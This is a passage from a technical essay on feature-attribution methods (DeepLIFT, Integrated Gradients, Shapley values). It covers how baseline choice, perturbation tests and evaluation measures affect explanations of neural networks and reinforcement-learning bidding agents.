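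Mamalakis and colleagues computed all four explanations with both Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, which is equivalent to DeepLIFT when it uses a single baseline. The two methods gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline. This is the clearest evidence that the baseline can matter more than the method, but it comes from an easy case. The network has only two hidden layers, of eight and five units, and the task is close to linear, which the researchers think explains the agreement.

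### Different questions or a wrong answer

This dependence on the baseline is arguably not a fault. Asking why 2022 was warmer than 1850–1880 is a different question from asking why it was cooler than 2025, so a good method should give different scores. Mamalakis and colleagues take this view and see the choice of baseline as an advantage, because it lets a scientist ask several questions about the same network. They think the choice matters more for networks that predict quantities. A classifier's other classes provide the comparison, so "why a cat?" naturally means "why a cat and not something else?", but "why 15.4°C?" needs a second temperature to compare it with, just as a bid of nine cents needs a second bid.

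The objection is right about explanations that name their baseline, which is why Mamalakis and colleagues want every study to state its baseline. But it doesn't justify a general claim such as "the agent relies mostly on feature 7". Without a stated baseline, readers will take that claim as a fact about the agent, though it may be true for one baseline and false for another. A researcher making such a claim should show that it holds for several reasonable baselines.

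Two baselines can also be used to answer the same question. For example, the average of 10,000 contexts estimates the mean of the distribution that produced them. If that average and the true mean lead to different rankings, at least one ranking contains an error. Other baselines lead to questions of little interest. Sunlight and the greenhouse effect explain why the Earth is at 15.4°C and not at 0°C, but that explanation tells a climate scientist little about global warming.

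A related mistake is to compare two methods that use different baselines. Gradient times input, for example, has a built-in baseline of zeros. Someone who compares its scores with Integrated Gradients scores measured from the average input could easily attribute all of the disagreement to the methods, when part of it comes from the baselines.

### Inputs the network never saw

A baseline can also be far from any training input. The network still returns an output there, but training has done nothing to make that output meaningful. In the climate study, the zero map appears in neither the training nor the test data, although the network happened to give a reasonable estimate for it.

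Integrated Gradients also evaluates the network at every step between the baseline and the input, and those points can be unrealistic even if the baseline and input are both realistic. Suppose two sensors always agree, with both reading about 0 or both reading about 1, and a network outputs their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), each sensor gets an attribution of ½.

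Suppose we now add the term 2(x₁ − x₂) to the network, but only where x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. No real pair of readings has a sum in that range, so the network's behaviour on real data doesn't change. The two readings are equal along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the term is always 0 there. But along the middle half of the line, its slope is 2 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, which adds 1 to the first score and subtracts 1 from the second. The scores become 1.5 and −0.5. They still add up to 1, so they pass the completeness check.

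DeepLIFT runs the network only at the two ends, so it needs a realistic baseline but not realistic points in between.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, show how hard it can be to find a realistic baseline for a moving system. They use three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, which describe a simplified flow of heated fluid:

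dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system circles one of two lobes for a while, then crosses to the other, and never repeats itself. Higgs and colleagues trained a network that predicts the system's state a short time ahead almost perfectly. They note that the system never visits the zero state, and they warn that an average state may never occur either. A short calculation shows that it doesn't occur here. The equations stay the same when x and y both change sign, so over a long run both average 0. But if x and y are ever exactly 0, the first two equations keep them there, and the third makes z shrink towards 0. The system would then settle at the zero state. Because it keeps moving, it can pass near its average state but never reach it.

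Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values, both using the average state as the baseline, gave similar results and ranked y first. Higgs and colleagues then calculated reference scores by applying each formula to the true equations instead of the network. For most methods, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for their own type of formula. The correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33 with the reference for the other type, such as when Integrated Gradients was compared with a reference for gradient times input. This doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two types differ in their formulas as well as their baselines. The study also leaves out DeepLIFT.

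With 50 independent standard normal features, almost every auction context lies between 5 and 9 standard deviations from the average context, so a baseline context with all 50 features at their average would practically never occur. This is less of a concern than it seems, because the logistic regression uses the context only through one weighted sum per advertisement, and an average value of that sum is common.

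### When the method matters more

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of the baseline and the method in one experiment. It compares three path methods, each with three baselines, on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The methods are Integrated Gradients; Guided Integrated Gradients, which at each step changes the pixels with the smallest gradients; and the paper's own proposal, Spectral Integrated Gradients, which brings in the large structures of the image before the fine detail.

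They scored each explanation by recording the classifier's confidence as they added pixels in order of attribution, and then as they removed pixels in the same order. The score is the result for adding minus the result for removing, so higher is better.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Range over baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
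| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |
| Range over methods | 0.189 | 0.060 | 0.025 | |

Switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to a blurred copy almost doubles its score and closes 78% of the gap to the spectral method with a zero baseline. With the blurred copy as the baseline, changing the method as well would raise the score by at most 0.010, and switching to the guided method would lower it.

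With a zero baseline, though, the method matters more. The three methods' scores differ by 0.189, while changing the baseline moves a score by at most 0.147. Averaged over the table, the two effects are about the same, at 0.086 for changing the baseline and 0.091 for changing the method. The spectral method's score hardly changes with the baseline. So the baseline is the larger factor for some methods, but not in general.

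The ranking of the methods also depends on the baseline. The guided method does best with the mean colour, and the spectral method does best with the other two. In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues followed common practice and used zeros for these three methods, which is the baseline that gives their own method its largest lead. They also published the less flattering results. The table covers only one classifier and gives no margins of error, so small differences such as 0.010 could be chance. The test also replaces the pixels it removes with other values, which may favour a baseline similar to those values.

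This comparison doesn't include DeepLIFT. The three path methods take different routes through the space of images, and they can disagree far more than Rescale and Integrated Gradients do on small ReLU networks. Rescale and Integrated Gradients differ so little on those networks that the choice of baseline matters more than the choice between them. This may not hold on transformers or other networks that often multiply activations together, where the two methods disagree strongly.

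### The true mean and the empirical mean

Chrysopoulos also reports that the choice of baseline affected how well DeepLIFT's scores matched his perturbation test. His contexts came from a simulator, so he knew the true mean of every feature. He ran DeepLIFT with that mean as the baseline and again with the empirical mean, the average of the contexts in his dataset, which is all anyone would have with real data. His charts show the comparison without giving figures.

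The trouble is that the two baselines are nearly the same. The average of N independent draws typically misses the true mean by the feature's standard deviation divided by √N:

| Contexts | Typical gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.004 |

Chrysopoulos says the features come from independent normal distributions but doesn't give their means or variances. Whatever those are, the gap at 10,000 contexts is about 1% of a standard deviation, or about 0.01 in the feature's own units if the distributions are standard normal.

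In a linear model, a gap of that size changes a feature's average absolute score by roughly 0.01%. Random variation in which 10,000 auctions the simulator draws changes the same average by about 0.75%. A gap this small could reorder two features only if they were almost exactly tied.

His results also don't fit this explanation. The empirical mean approaches the true mean as the dataset grows, so the two baselines should give increasingly similar results. But he reports specifically for the true mean that larger datasets consistently improve the worst results.

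Random noise, rather than the baseline, may have caused the difference. Chrysopoulos got better results by explaining the bid the agent actually drew than by explaining its average bid, and a drawn bid contains random noise. If the two runs used different draws, their results would have differed even with identical baselines. His main measure also compares exact positions in the ranking, so when two nearly tied features swap places, both count as wrong.

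A tiny shift in the baseline could matter if two advertisements are almost equally attractive in the average context. The shift could change which one the agent picks there, and the bid at the baseline could then jump, changing every score measured from it. This is unlikely for any one agent, because with 50 features, a gap of 0.01 in each puts the two baselines only 0.07 apart, while a typical context is about 7 away. It could still have happened to one or two of his 15 agents.

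The comparison is therefore weak evidence that explanations are sensitive to the baseline. Repeating DeepLIFT several times with the same baseline and new random draws would show how much of the difference was noise. Moving half of the baseline values by a full standard deviation would be a much stronger test, and would take about ten more seconds with DeepLIFT.

### Choosing a baseline for a policy

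An agent's observations usually describe a situation, such as positions, speeds and distances, and the agent's own actions help to decide which situations it meets. Four kinds of baseline suggest themselves:

| Baseline | What the scores explain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | The difference from an observation of zeros | Zero may be extreme or impossible |
| Average visited state | What is unusual about this situation for this agent | It changes with the policy, and may never occur |
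| Reset state, where an episode starts | What has changed since the start | The start may call for an unusual action |
| A state where the agent acts differently | Why it took this action and not another | Many such states exist |

A baseline of zeros is easy to use and the same for every agent. It works well if zero means something neutral, as it does for a pole standing upright and still in a balancing task, but badly for a robot's distance sensor, where zero means the robot is touching a wall. If the programmer has standardised the observations, zero is the average, and the first two rows of the table become the same.

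The average visited state is the natural counterpart of the average input, but it can combine feature values that never occur together. If a car spends half its time in the left lane and half in the right, its average position is on the line between them. A traffic light in the average state might be 50% green, 40% red and 10% amber.

Using each agent's own average state as the baseline can also mislead comparisons between agents. Suppose two driving agents both brake 0.1 units harder for each extra metre per second of speed, but the first accelerates less and averages 10 metres per second, while the second averages 20. When both are travelling at 25, speed gets a score of 0.1 × (25 − 10) = 1.5 for the first agent and 0.1 × (25 − 20) = 0.5 for the second. A researcher could easily conclude that the first agent relies on speed three times as much when braking, although both respond to it identically.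 Using the same baseline for both, such as the average over both agents' states, removes this difference, but that baseline may be a situation that one of them rarely encounters.

The reset state avoids both problems. It is a real situation, every agent has encountered it, and it doesn't depend on the policy. But it may not be a typical state. A racing car starts from a standstill, where full throttle is the only sensible action, so every later decision would be explained as a departure from full throttle. Many environments also choose the starting state at random, so the user must pick one or average over several.

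A state where the agent acts differently fits the question people often ask, which is why the agent did this and not that. It also leaves a great deal of freedom. Consider an agent that turns left when x₁ + 0.5x₂ is above 0 and right when it is below. At (1, 1) the sum is 1.5 and the agent turns left. These three baselines all lie on the boundary, so the tiniest further step would make it turn right:

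| Baseline | How it was found | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | Change x₁ only | 1.5 | 0 |
| (1, −2) | Change x₂ only | 0 | 1.5 |
| (−0.2, 0.4) | Smallest total distance | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The decision, the agent and the alternative are the same in every row, but the credit still shifts from one feature to the other. If the baseline is the nearest such state, the choice depends on the units of the features, and the search can also find an unrealistic state.

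AuctionGym avoids several of these difficulties. The simulator draws each context independently of earlier bids, so the average context is the same for every agent, and there is no reset state because each auction is separate. Chrysopoulos considers the mean context the most reasonable baseline for this problem, which seems right when explaining the whole function from context to bid. Averaging only over the auctions an agent won would be less safe, as would explaining the policy network on its own, because that network's inputs depend on the agent.

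Even in AuctionGym, recording which advertisement each agent picks at the baseline is useful. If the agent picks the same advertisement at the baseline as in the auction under study, the scores explain why its bid for that advertisement went up or down. Otherwise, they also reflect the switch between advertisements. The baseline therefore also affects how much the DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients scores can differ.

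### Averaging over several baselines

If no single baseline is right, one response is to use many and average the scores, as DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients do. The best argument for this is that it can give credit to a feature whose average value is itself informative. Take a network that computes the distance of x from 0:

F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x is equally often 1 and −1, and the output is 1 in both cases. The agent now observes x = 0, and the output is 0. A single baseline at the mean, 0, gives x a score of 0, even though the output is 1 lower than it is for either of the usual values. Using 1 and −1 as separate baselines gives x a score of −1 each time, so the average score is also −1.

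In a linear model, one run with the average baseline gives the same scores as averaging over many baselines, with a fraction of the computation. This is because the average of wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the average bᵢ. The same is true of the rescaled scores for a bid if the agent would choose the same advertisement in every case and the shared slope doesn't change between baselines.

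This may explain why DeepSHAP did badly in the thesis. Chrysopoulos used 10 inputs as baselines and found the results poor compared with the other methods. The average of 10 random contexts typically differs from the true mean by 0.32 standard deviations in each feature, over 30 times the gap between his two means for DeepLIFT. Captum uses the same 10 baselines for every input, so the errors don't average out over the dataset. In a linear model, a feature whose baseline is off by 0.6 standard deviations gets an average absolute score about 17% too high. That is enough to rank it above a feature with a somewhat larger weight, and with 50 features there will be many such pairs. With 100 baselines the typical error falls to 0.1 standard deviations, but his runs with 100 took hours.

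A solution that uses less compute would be to draw 10 new baselines for each input. The number of rows stays the same, but the direction of the errors now varies between inputs. In a linear model with independent normal features, this raises every feature's average absolute score by the same 5%, so their ranking doesn't change.

Random baselines also make individual scores less precise. Sturmfels and colleagues found that Expected Gradients needs more samples than Integrated Gradients before its scores sum to the correct total. They leave open whether this is worthwhile to avoid a single baseline's failure to score input values that match it. In their own test, which removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images, baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most of the others. They decline to name a best baseline, partly because the results depend on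 how the test removes pixels.

Averaging scores over several baselines can also hide disagreement between them. If x is 0 and its weight is 1, a baseline of −1 gives a score of 1 and a baseline of 1 gives a score of −1. The average is 0, which is also the score of a feature that the network ignores. In an auction, the agent may choose the same advertisement for some baselines as it does for the actual input, and a different one for others. The average then mixes an explanation of the bid with an explanation of the change in advertisement. Reporting the spread of the scores along with their average would show the disagreement, and grouping the baselines by the chosen advertisement would keep the two explanations separate.

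Using a distribution of baselines still requires choosing where they come from. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether it merely postpones the choice of baseline, and they regard the training data as the best-justified source. For a policy, the obvious equivalent is the set of states it visited, which differs from agent to agent. Drawing the same number of states from each agent and using the combined set for all of them would at least keep the comparison fair.

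## How to tell whether an attribution is right

Chrysopoulos distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how acceptable it seems to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model does. The two can conflict. If a badly trained agent bids according to an irrelevant feature, an explanation that attributes the bids to this feature will look strange, but it is faithful and exposes the fault. A more plausible explanation would hide the fault. In AuctionGym, nobody can judge plausibility because the context features are meaningless random numbers.

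### Comparison with the simulator's parameters

A simulator can supply the true answer to part of the problem. AuctionGym calculates the true conversion probability of an advertisement a as

σ(φₐ · x + βₐ)

where σ is the sigmoid, x is the context, and the weights φₐ and the constant βₐ are numbers that the simulator draws once at the start. A feature with a large weight matters a lot for that advertisement. If an agent has learned the probabilities well, the average absolute attributions for its conversion model should rank the features in the same order as the sizes of the weights in φₐ. This assumes that all features vary by similar amounts, because a feature that varies twice as much gets an average score twice as large.

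The test measures errors in the agent and in the explanation together. Suppose the true weights are 3 and 1, but an agent that rarely won an auction has learned 0.5 and 2. A faithful explanation would rank the second feature first and be scored as wrong, while an unfaithful one that ranked the first feature first would get full marks. Chrysopoulos acknowledges that the agents' errors affect his scores in this way. The conversion model is a logistic regression, so the two errors are easy to separate. Comparing the learned weights with the true ones measures how well the agent learned, and comparing the attributions with the learned weights measures how faithful the explanation is.

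The simulator provides no such answer for the bid, because it determines how users respond to an advertisement but not how an agent should bid.

### Changing the input and watching the output

Chrysopoulos checks attributions for bids with a perturbation test. He multiplies one feature by a constant, records how much the bid changes, and restores the feature before changing the next. He averages the absolute changes over many auctions to get one number per feature, then compares the ranking of features by this number with their ranking by attribution. He uses different auctions for the attributions and the test, because using the same ones made small datasets look better than they were.

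This test queries the trained model directly, so a badly trained agent can still get a faithful explanation. But it measures only the response to one change. Both inputs would appear irrelevant in the two-input network whose output stops rising once they add up to 1. A changed input may also be unlike anything in the training data. Chrysopoulos changes only one feature at a time to limit this problem.

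Because the agent's bids are random, the order of the weaker features is also partly random. The agent draws its shading factor with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so for an expected value of 15 cents the bid varies by about 0.15 cents by chance. If the test draws a new factor for each bid, a feature with no effect shows an average absolute change of 0.169 cents, and a feature that moves the bid by 0.05 cents shows 0.174. Averaging doesn't remove this noise because absolute values can't cancel.

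### Three measures and what guessing scores on them

Chrysopoulos uses three measures to compare a list of attributions with a reference list, which holds either the true weights or the results of the perturbation test:

- Cosine similarity is a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) for two lists a and b. It equals 1 when the lists are proportional.
- Total ordering is the share of features that have exactly the same rank in both lists.
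- Top-k recall is the share of the k highest features in the reference list that are also among the k highest attributions.

He uses two random vectors to show how cosine similarity can mislead. Their cosine similarity is 0.959, but their total ordering is only 0.2. The similarity is high because absolute values are never negative, so any two lists of them point in broadly the same direction.

An explanation's scores are easier to interpret next to those of a random explanation. In a random ranking of d features, each feature has a 1/d chance of landing on its correct rank. On average one feature does so, which makes the total ordering score, the fraction of features ranked correctly, 1/d. A random choice of k features contains each of the true top k with probability k/d, so its average recall is k/d. The random score for cosine similarity in the table is based on the assumption that both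 lists are absolute values of independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Average score of a random explanation | 5 features | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ordering | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Top-3 recall | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

If total ordering falls as the number of features grows, part of the fall comes from the measure, because a random ranking scores lower on average when there are more features. The formula (score − chance) / (1 − chance) corrects for this, where chance is the average score of a random ranking. A score of 0.60 with 5 features and a score of 0.51 with 50 both become 0.5, halfway between chance and a perfect score. Luck also matters more with few features. A random ranking of five features scores 0.4 or more about a quarter of the time.

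Having more features also makes them harder to order, and the correction doesn't remove this effect. If the weights come from the same distribution, 50 of them lie about ten times closer together than 5 do, so an error too small to reorder 5 features can easily reorder 50. Even a few misordered pairs can greatly lower the total ordering. Suppose an explanation ranks 50 features correctly except that it puts the least important one first. Every other feature moves down one place, so the total ordering is 0, which is worse than guessing, although 96% of all pairs of features are still in the correct order. A rank correlation would be a better choice because it takes account of how far features move.

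Chrysopoulos added top-k recall because it penalizes small swaps less. But it ignores the order within the top k, and its chance level also falls as the dimension d grows unless k grows in proportion.

### The test has a baseline of its own

In a linear model, setting feature i to 0 changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, which is the score that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give with a baseline of zeros. Setting the feature to another value bᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which is their score with baseline b. A perturbation test therefore favours attributions whose baseline matches the values the test substitutes.

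Multiplying a feature by a constant c changes the output by (1 − c)wᵢxᵢ, which ranks the features in the same order as setting them to 0. The test that Chrysopoulos describes therefore uses a baseline of 0, but he measured his DeepLIFT attributions from the mean. The two baselines are the same if every feature has a mean of 0, but he doesn't report the means. Suppose two features have weights of 1 and 0.5, means of 0 and 3, and standard deviations of 1. With the mean as the baseline, the average absolute attributions are 0.80 and 0.40. Setting each feature to 0 changes the output by 0.80 and 1.50 on average. This reverses the ranking, so the total ordering is 0 even though both sets of numbers are correct.

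A better test for AuctionGym would replace the feature with its value from another randomly chosen auction. In a linear model with normal features, the average changes in output, here 1.13 and 0.56, put the features in the same order as attributions measured from the mean. The simulator draws its features independently, so the altered context is as realistic as any other.

Matching the baselines makes the comparison fairer but also more circular, because the test then can't fail in a linear model. In a nonlinear model, it compares the attributions with the results of occlusion, and anyone who treats those results as the truth could report them as the explanation instead.

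### When the test decides which method wins

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in the two most popular faithfulness tests for image classifiers. Deletion replaces pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and adds up the model's outputs along the way. A low total is good, because removing the important pixels should reduce the output quickly. Insertion starts from an image of only replacement values and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high total is good.

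The proof for linear models relies on the first pixel removed staying out for the whole test. If the replacement value is 0, removing pixel i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best order starts with the largest wᵢxᵢ. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline give this order, as do gradient times input and occlusion, because all four produce the same scores in a linear model.

Their second result concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. The best order then depends only on the weights, and Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient wins. The proof has a sign error. Such noise averages ½, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, and the order given by the plain gradient produces the worst Deletion score, not the best. The conclusion does hold if the test subtracts the noise. The model 2x₁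 + x₂ with an input of (1, 4) shows all three cases, with the lower total in each row being the better one:

| What the test does to a feature | Total if x₁ goes first | Total if x₂ goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Subtracts noise averaging ½ | 9.5 | 10 |
| Adds noise averaging ½ | 14.5 | 14 |

The plain gradient ranks x₁ first because its weight is larger. Gradient times input ranks x₂ first because 1 × 4 is more than 2 × 1. Each method wins under some version of the test, so the main claim holds despite the error. Even for a linear model, which method looks most faithful depends on how the test removes features.

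Picard and colleagues then tested two image classifiers on more than 20,000 explanations, with up to 11 kinds of replacement, including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. For the ResNet50 classifier, the Deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. The Insertion ranking was much steadier, but this was because, on average, 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from the network's training data. The score therefore mostly reflects how the network handles unusual images. Most of the Deletion score came from fairly normal images. Subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score, as Kim and colleagues did when they compared path methods on photographs, didn't give a stable ranking.

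A good replacement for part of an image should remove information without making the image look strange, and none of the existing ones does both. Generating realistic content from the rest of the picture doesn't solve this, because it can leave the evidence in place. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator will replace the snow with more snow.

The proposed remedy is to make a replacement image for each network. An optimiser adjusts the image until the units in the last hidden layer are as close to 0 as possible, so that the image carries almost no information for that network. It also keeps the dataset's typical mix of coarse and fine detail, so the image stays fairly natural. This gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data. But that doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is correct, and the optimiser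 may not find the best image. The idea also works poorly for bidding, where zeros in the last hidden layer still produce a particular bid.

### Why completeness is not enough

Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so it doesn't test whether they are faithful to the model. A method that ignores the model's workings can satisfy it by dividing F(x) − F(x′) equally among all the features. Sarpong and Commey point out that a statement such as "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method, not a finding about a particular model. A small completeness gap is therefore evidence about the calculation and doesn't show how well the scores describe the model. In the thesis, one change to the agents' model reduced the gap but made the explanations worse.

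*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops the completeness requirement, calling it "overly restrictive" and showing that requiring it without a baseline leads to a contradiction. The paper keeps only linearity from the earlier axioms and builds attributions from simple functions whose explanation is clear.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Completeness can even get in the way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed a little, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. Two networks with one input show the difficulty:

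A(x) = ⅓ReLU(x) + ⅔ReLU(x − 1.5)

B(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1.5)

Networks A and B both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But raising x from 2 to 2.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9. You can't tell from the score which way the output will move when x changes slightly, because the score also depends on what the network does far from the input, between 0 and 1.5.

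The theorem generalises this example to methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Let p be the probability of recognising a rising model in the worst case, and q the same for a falling model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

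p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem requires a baseline that differs enough from the input and a class of models whose outputs can vary freely between the two. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

Integrated Gradients meets both conditions on the method. DeepLIFT is always complete with the right rules, but it may not satisfy the linearity condition for every network, because its scores depend on how a network arranges its computation. The proof still applies to DeepLIFT because the counterexamples are sums of functions of one feature each. If a separate small network computes each function, completeness alone determines the DeepLIFT scores.

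The theorem concerns guarantees across a whole class of models, and it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead in trained networks. For both A and B, a score of 1 correctly gives the difference between the output at 2 and the output at 0. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, where dividing each score by the feature's difference from the baseline recovers the weight exactly. In a logistic regression, such as AuctionGym's conversion model, the same division recovers the sign of each weight.

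However, attributions can have misleading signs even for very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that, for certain sets of baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. Their calculation assumes that the baselines average 0. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0, the attribution is a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between ½ and 1, which happens about 15% of the time.

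They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. For 20 examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the network's response. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they also performed close to random guessing on images.

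This poor result comes partly from how they read the scores. They predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if its attribution was above a threshold. With the average input as the baseline, this fails even in a linear model. If the weight is 1 and the feature is 1 below its average, the attribution is −1, although raising the feature would raise the output. With the minimum value of every feature as the baseline, no feature can be below its baseline, so the problem disappears. This probably helps to explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with the minimum baseline than with the average. Dividing each score by the feature's difference from its baseline would have been a fairer test, but the theorem would still apply, since A and B would both get ½.

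Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Their example is testing whether changing 10 features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, roughly 20,000 evaluations detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never report one that doesn't exist. A small bidding network could run these in seconds for one auction, but 10,000 auctions would take 200 million evaluations. The number of evaluations needed also grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

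Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, object on different grounds that we can learn almost nothing from some explanations, even perfectly faithful ones. They start with all the functions the model might be, given its output for one input, and keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning its functions are less able to fit random noise. By this standard, the gradient at a single point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have that slope at the point and do almost anything a short distance away.

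Their proof uses the plain gradient at the input. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients at other points on the line from the baseline to the input, so the result doesn't automatically cover it, and they don't analyse DeepLIFT in the same way. They prove that gradients become informative when the model is known to have small slopes and little curvature. Another remedy is to state how large a region around the input the explanation covers. For an AuctionGym bid, one could report how far the context can move before the agent picks a different advertisement.

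## Making a policy explainable by these methods

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients explain one number at a time, but most policy networks return several. An agent that picks from a few actions typically computes a score s for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(s(a)) / Σ exp(s(b)), with the sum over all actions b

The agent may also have a second network that estimates how much reward it will collect. The same features can rank differently depending on whether the method explains a score, a probability or a reward estimate.

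### Scores, probabilities and means

Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, which is why Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the score that enters a sigmoid. With softmax, the scores have a problem of their own. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a feature can contribute a lot to an action's score without affecting the choice. Take an agent that either brakes or accelerates:

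s(brake) = 3x₁ + x₂

s(accelerate) = 3x₁ − x₂

Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting each feature's mean contribution over all actions. With an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the correction gives:

| Contribution to | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Score for braking | 3 | 1 |
| Score for accelerating | 3 | −1 |
| Mean of the two | 3 | 0 |
| Braking, corrected | 0 | 1 |
| Accelerating, corrected | 0 | −1 |

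The probability of braking is σ(2x₂), so x₁ has no influence on it. Without the correction, x₁ looks three times as important as x₂.

The correction works less well with many actions, because the mean includes contributions to the scores of actions that the agent would never take. Suppose only two of ten actions are likely, and a feature adds 1 to the scores of the other eight without making any of them likely. The feature's mean contribution is 0.8, so its corrected contribution to each of the two likely actions is −0.8, although it hardly changes their probabilities. Explaining the difference between the chosen action's score and the runner-up's avoids this problem.

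For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the network often returns the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. Any exact angle has a probability of 0, so there is no useful probability to explain. For policies with a fixed standard deviation, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) explain the mean instead in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. If the standard deviation varies, it needs its own explanation. For example, fog might make a driving agent's steering more erratic without changing its average angle, so explaining only the mean would give fog a score of 0.

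### What the agent does and what it gains

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse when they explain an agent. Behaviour is the action the agent takes, the outcome is the reward it can expect as a result, and a prediction is an estimate of that reward.

In one example, a car follows road signs past two junctions. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for reaching the destination, so the expected total is 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to the destination by an equally long route, but turning right at the second would take the car off the map and end the trip.

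They use Shapley values, but instead of setting a missing feature to a baseline value, they average over all the states the agent visits that match the known features. Direction and distance get equal scores in every case:

| What the scores explain | Each feature's score, first junction | Each feature's score, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
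| Prediction: estimated reward | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: expected reward | 0 | 2.5 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn, but the turn doesn't affect the reward, so the outcome scores are 0. The prediction scores are negative because 8 points is below the average of 8.5 for the two junctions. At the second junction, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn at random and average 4 points. Reading either part of the sign raises this to 9, and the two features share the 5-point increase.

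DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can explain behaviour when applied to the policy network, and predicted rewards when applied to the network that estimates them. They can't normally explain outcomes, because outcomes also depend on how the environment responds, which neither network computes.

Prediction scores are a poor substitute for outcome scores, as noughts and crosses shows. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so an accurate reward estimate is 0 in every position and every feature gets a prediction score of 0. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, Beechey and colleagues find that the opponent's two marks have the highest outcome scores, because the agent needs to see them to know where to block. Similarly, an explanation of a bid doesn't show which features help the bidder make money.

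These Shapley values describe which information predicts the action, whereas DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients describe which inputs the network uses. Direction and distance get equal Shapley scores because either part of the sign is enough to tell the junctions apart, and they would do so even if the policy network ignored distance. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients would give distance a score of 0 if all the network's weights on it were 0.

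Drawing the missing features independently of the known ones would also give an unused feature an attribution of 0, but it could produce a sign that points left and reads 10 miles, a combination the car never encounters. *ReShap* (2026) also warns that simply masking features can create states unlike those the policy was trained on.

### What FastSVERL costs

Computing exact Shapley values of this kind requires an average over the agent's states for every subset of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, NeurIPS 2025) introduces FastSVERL, a method that trains neural networks to estimate the values.

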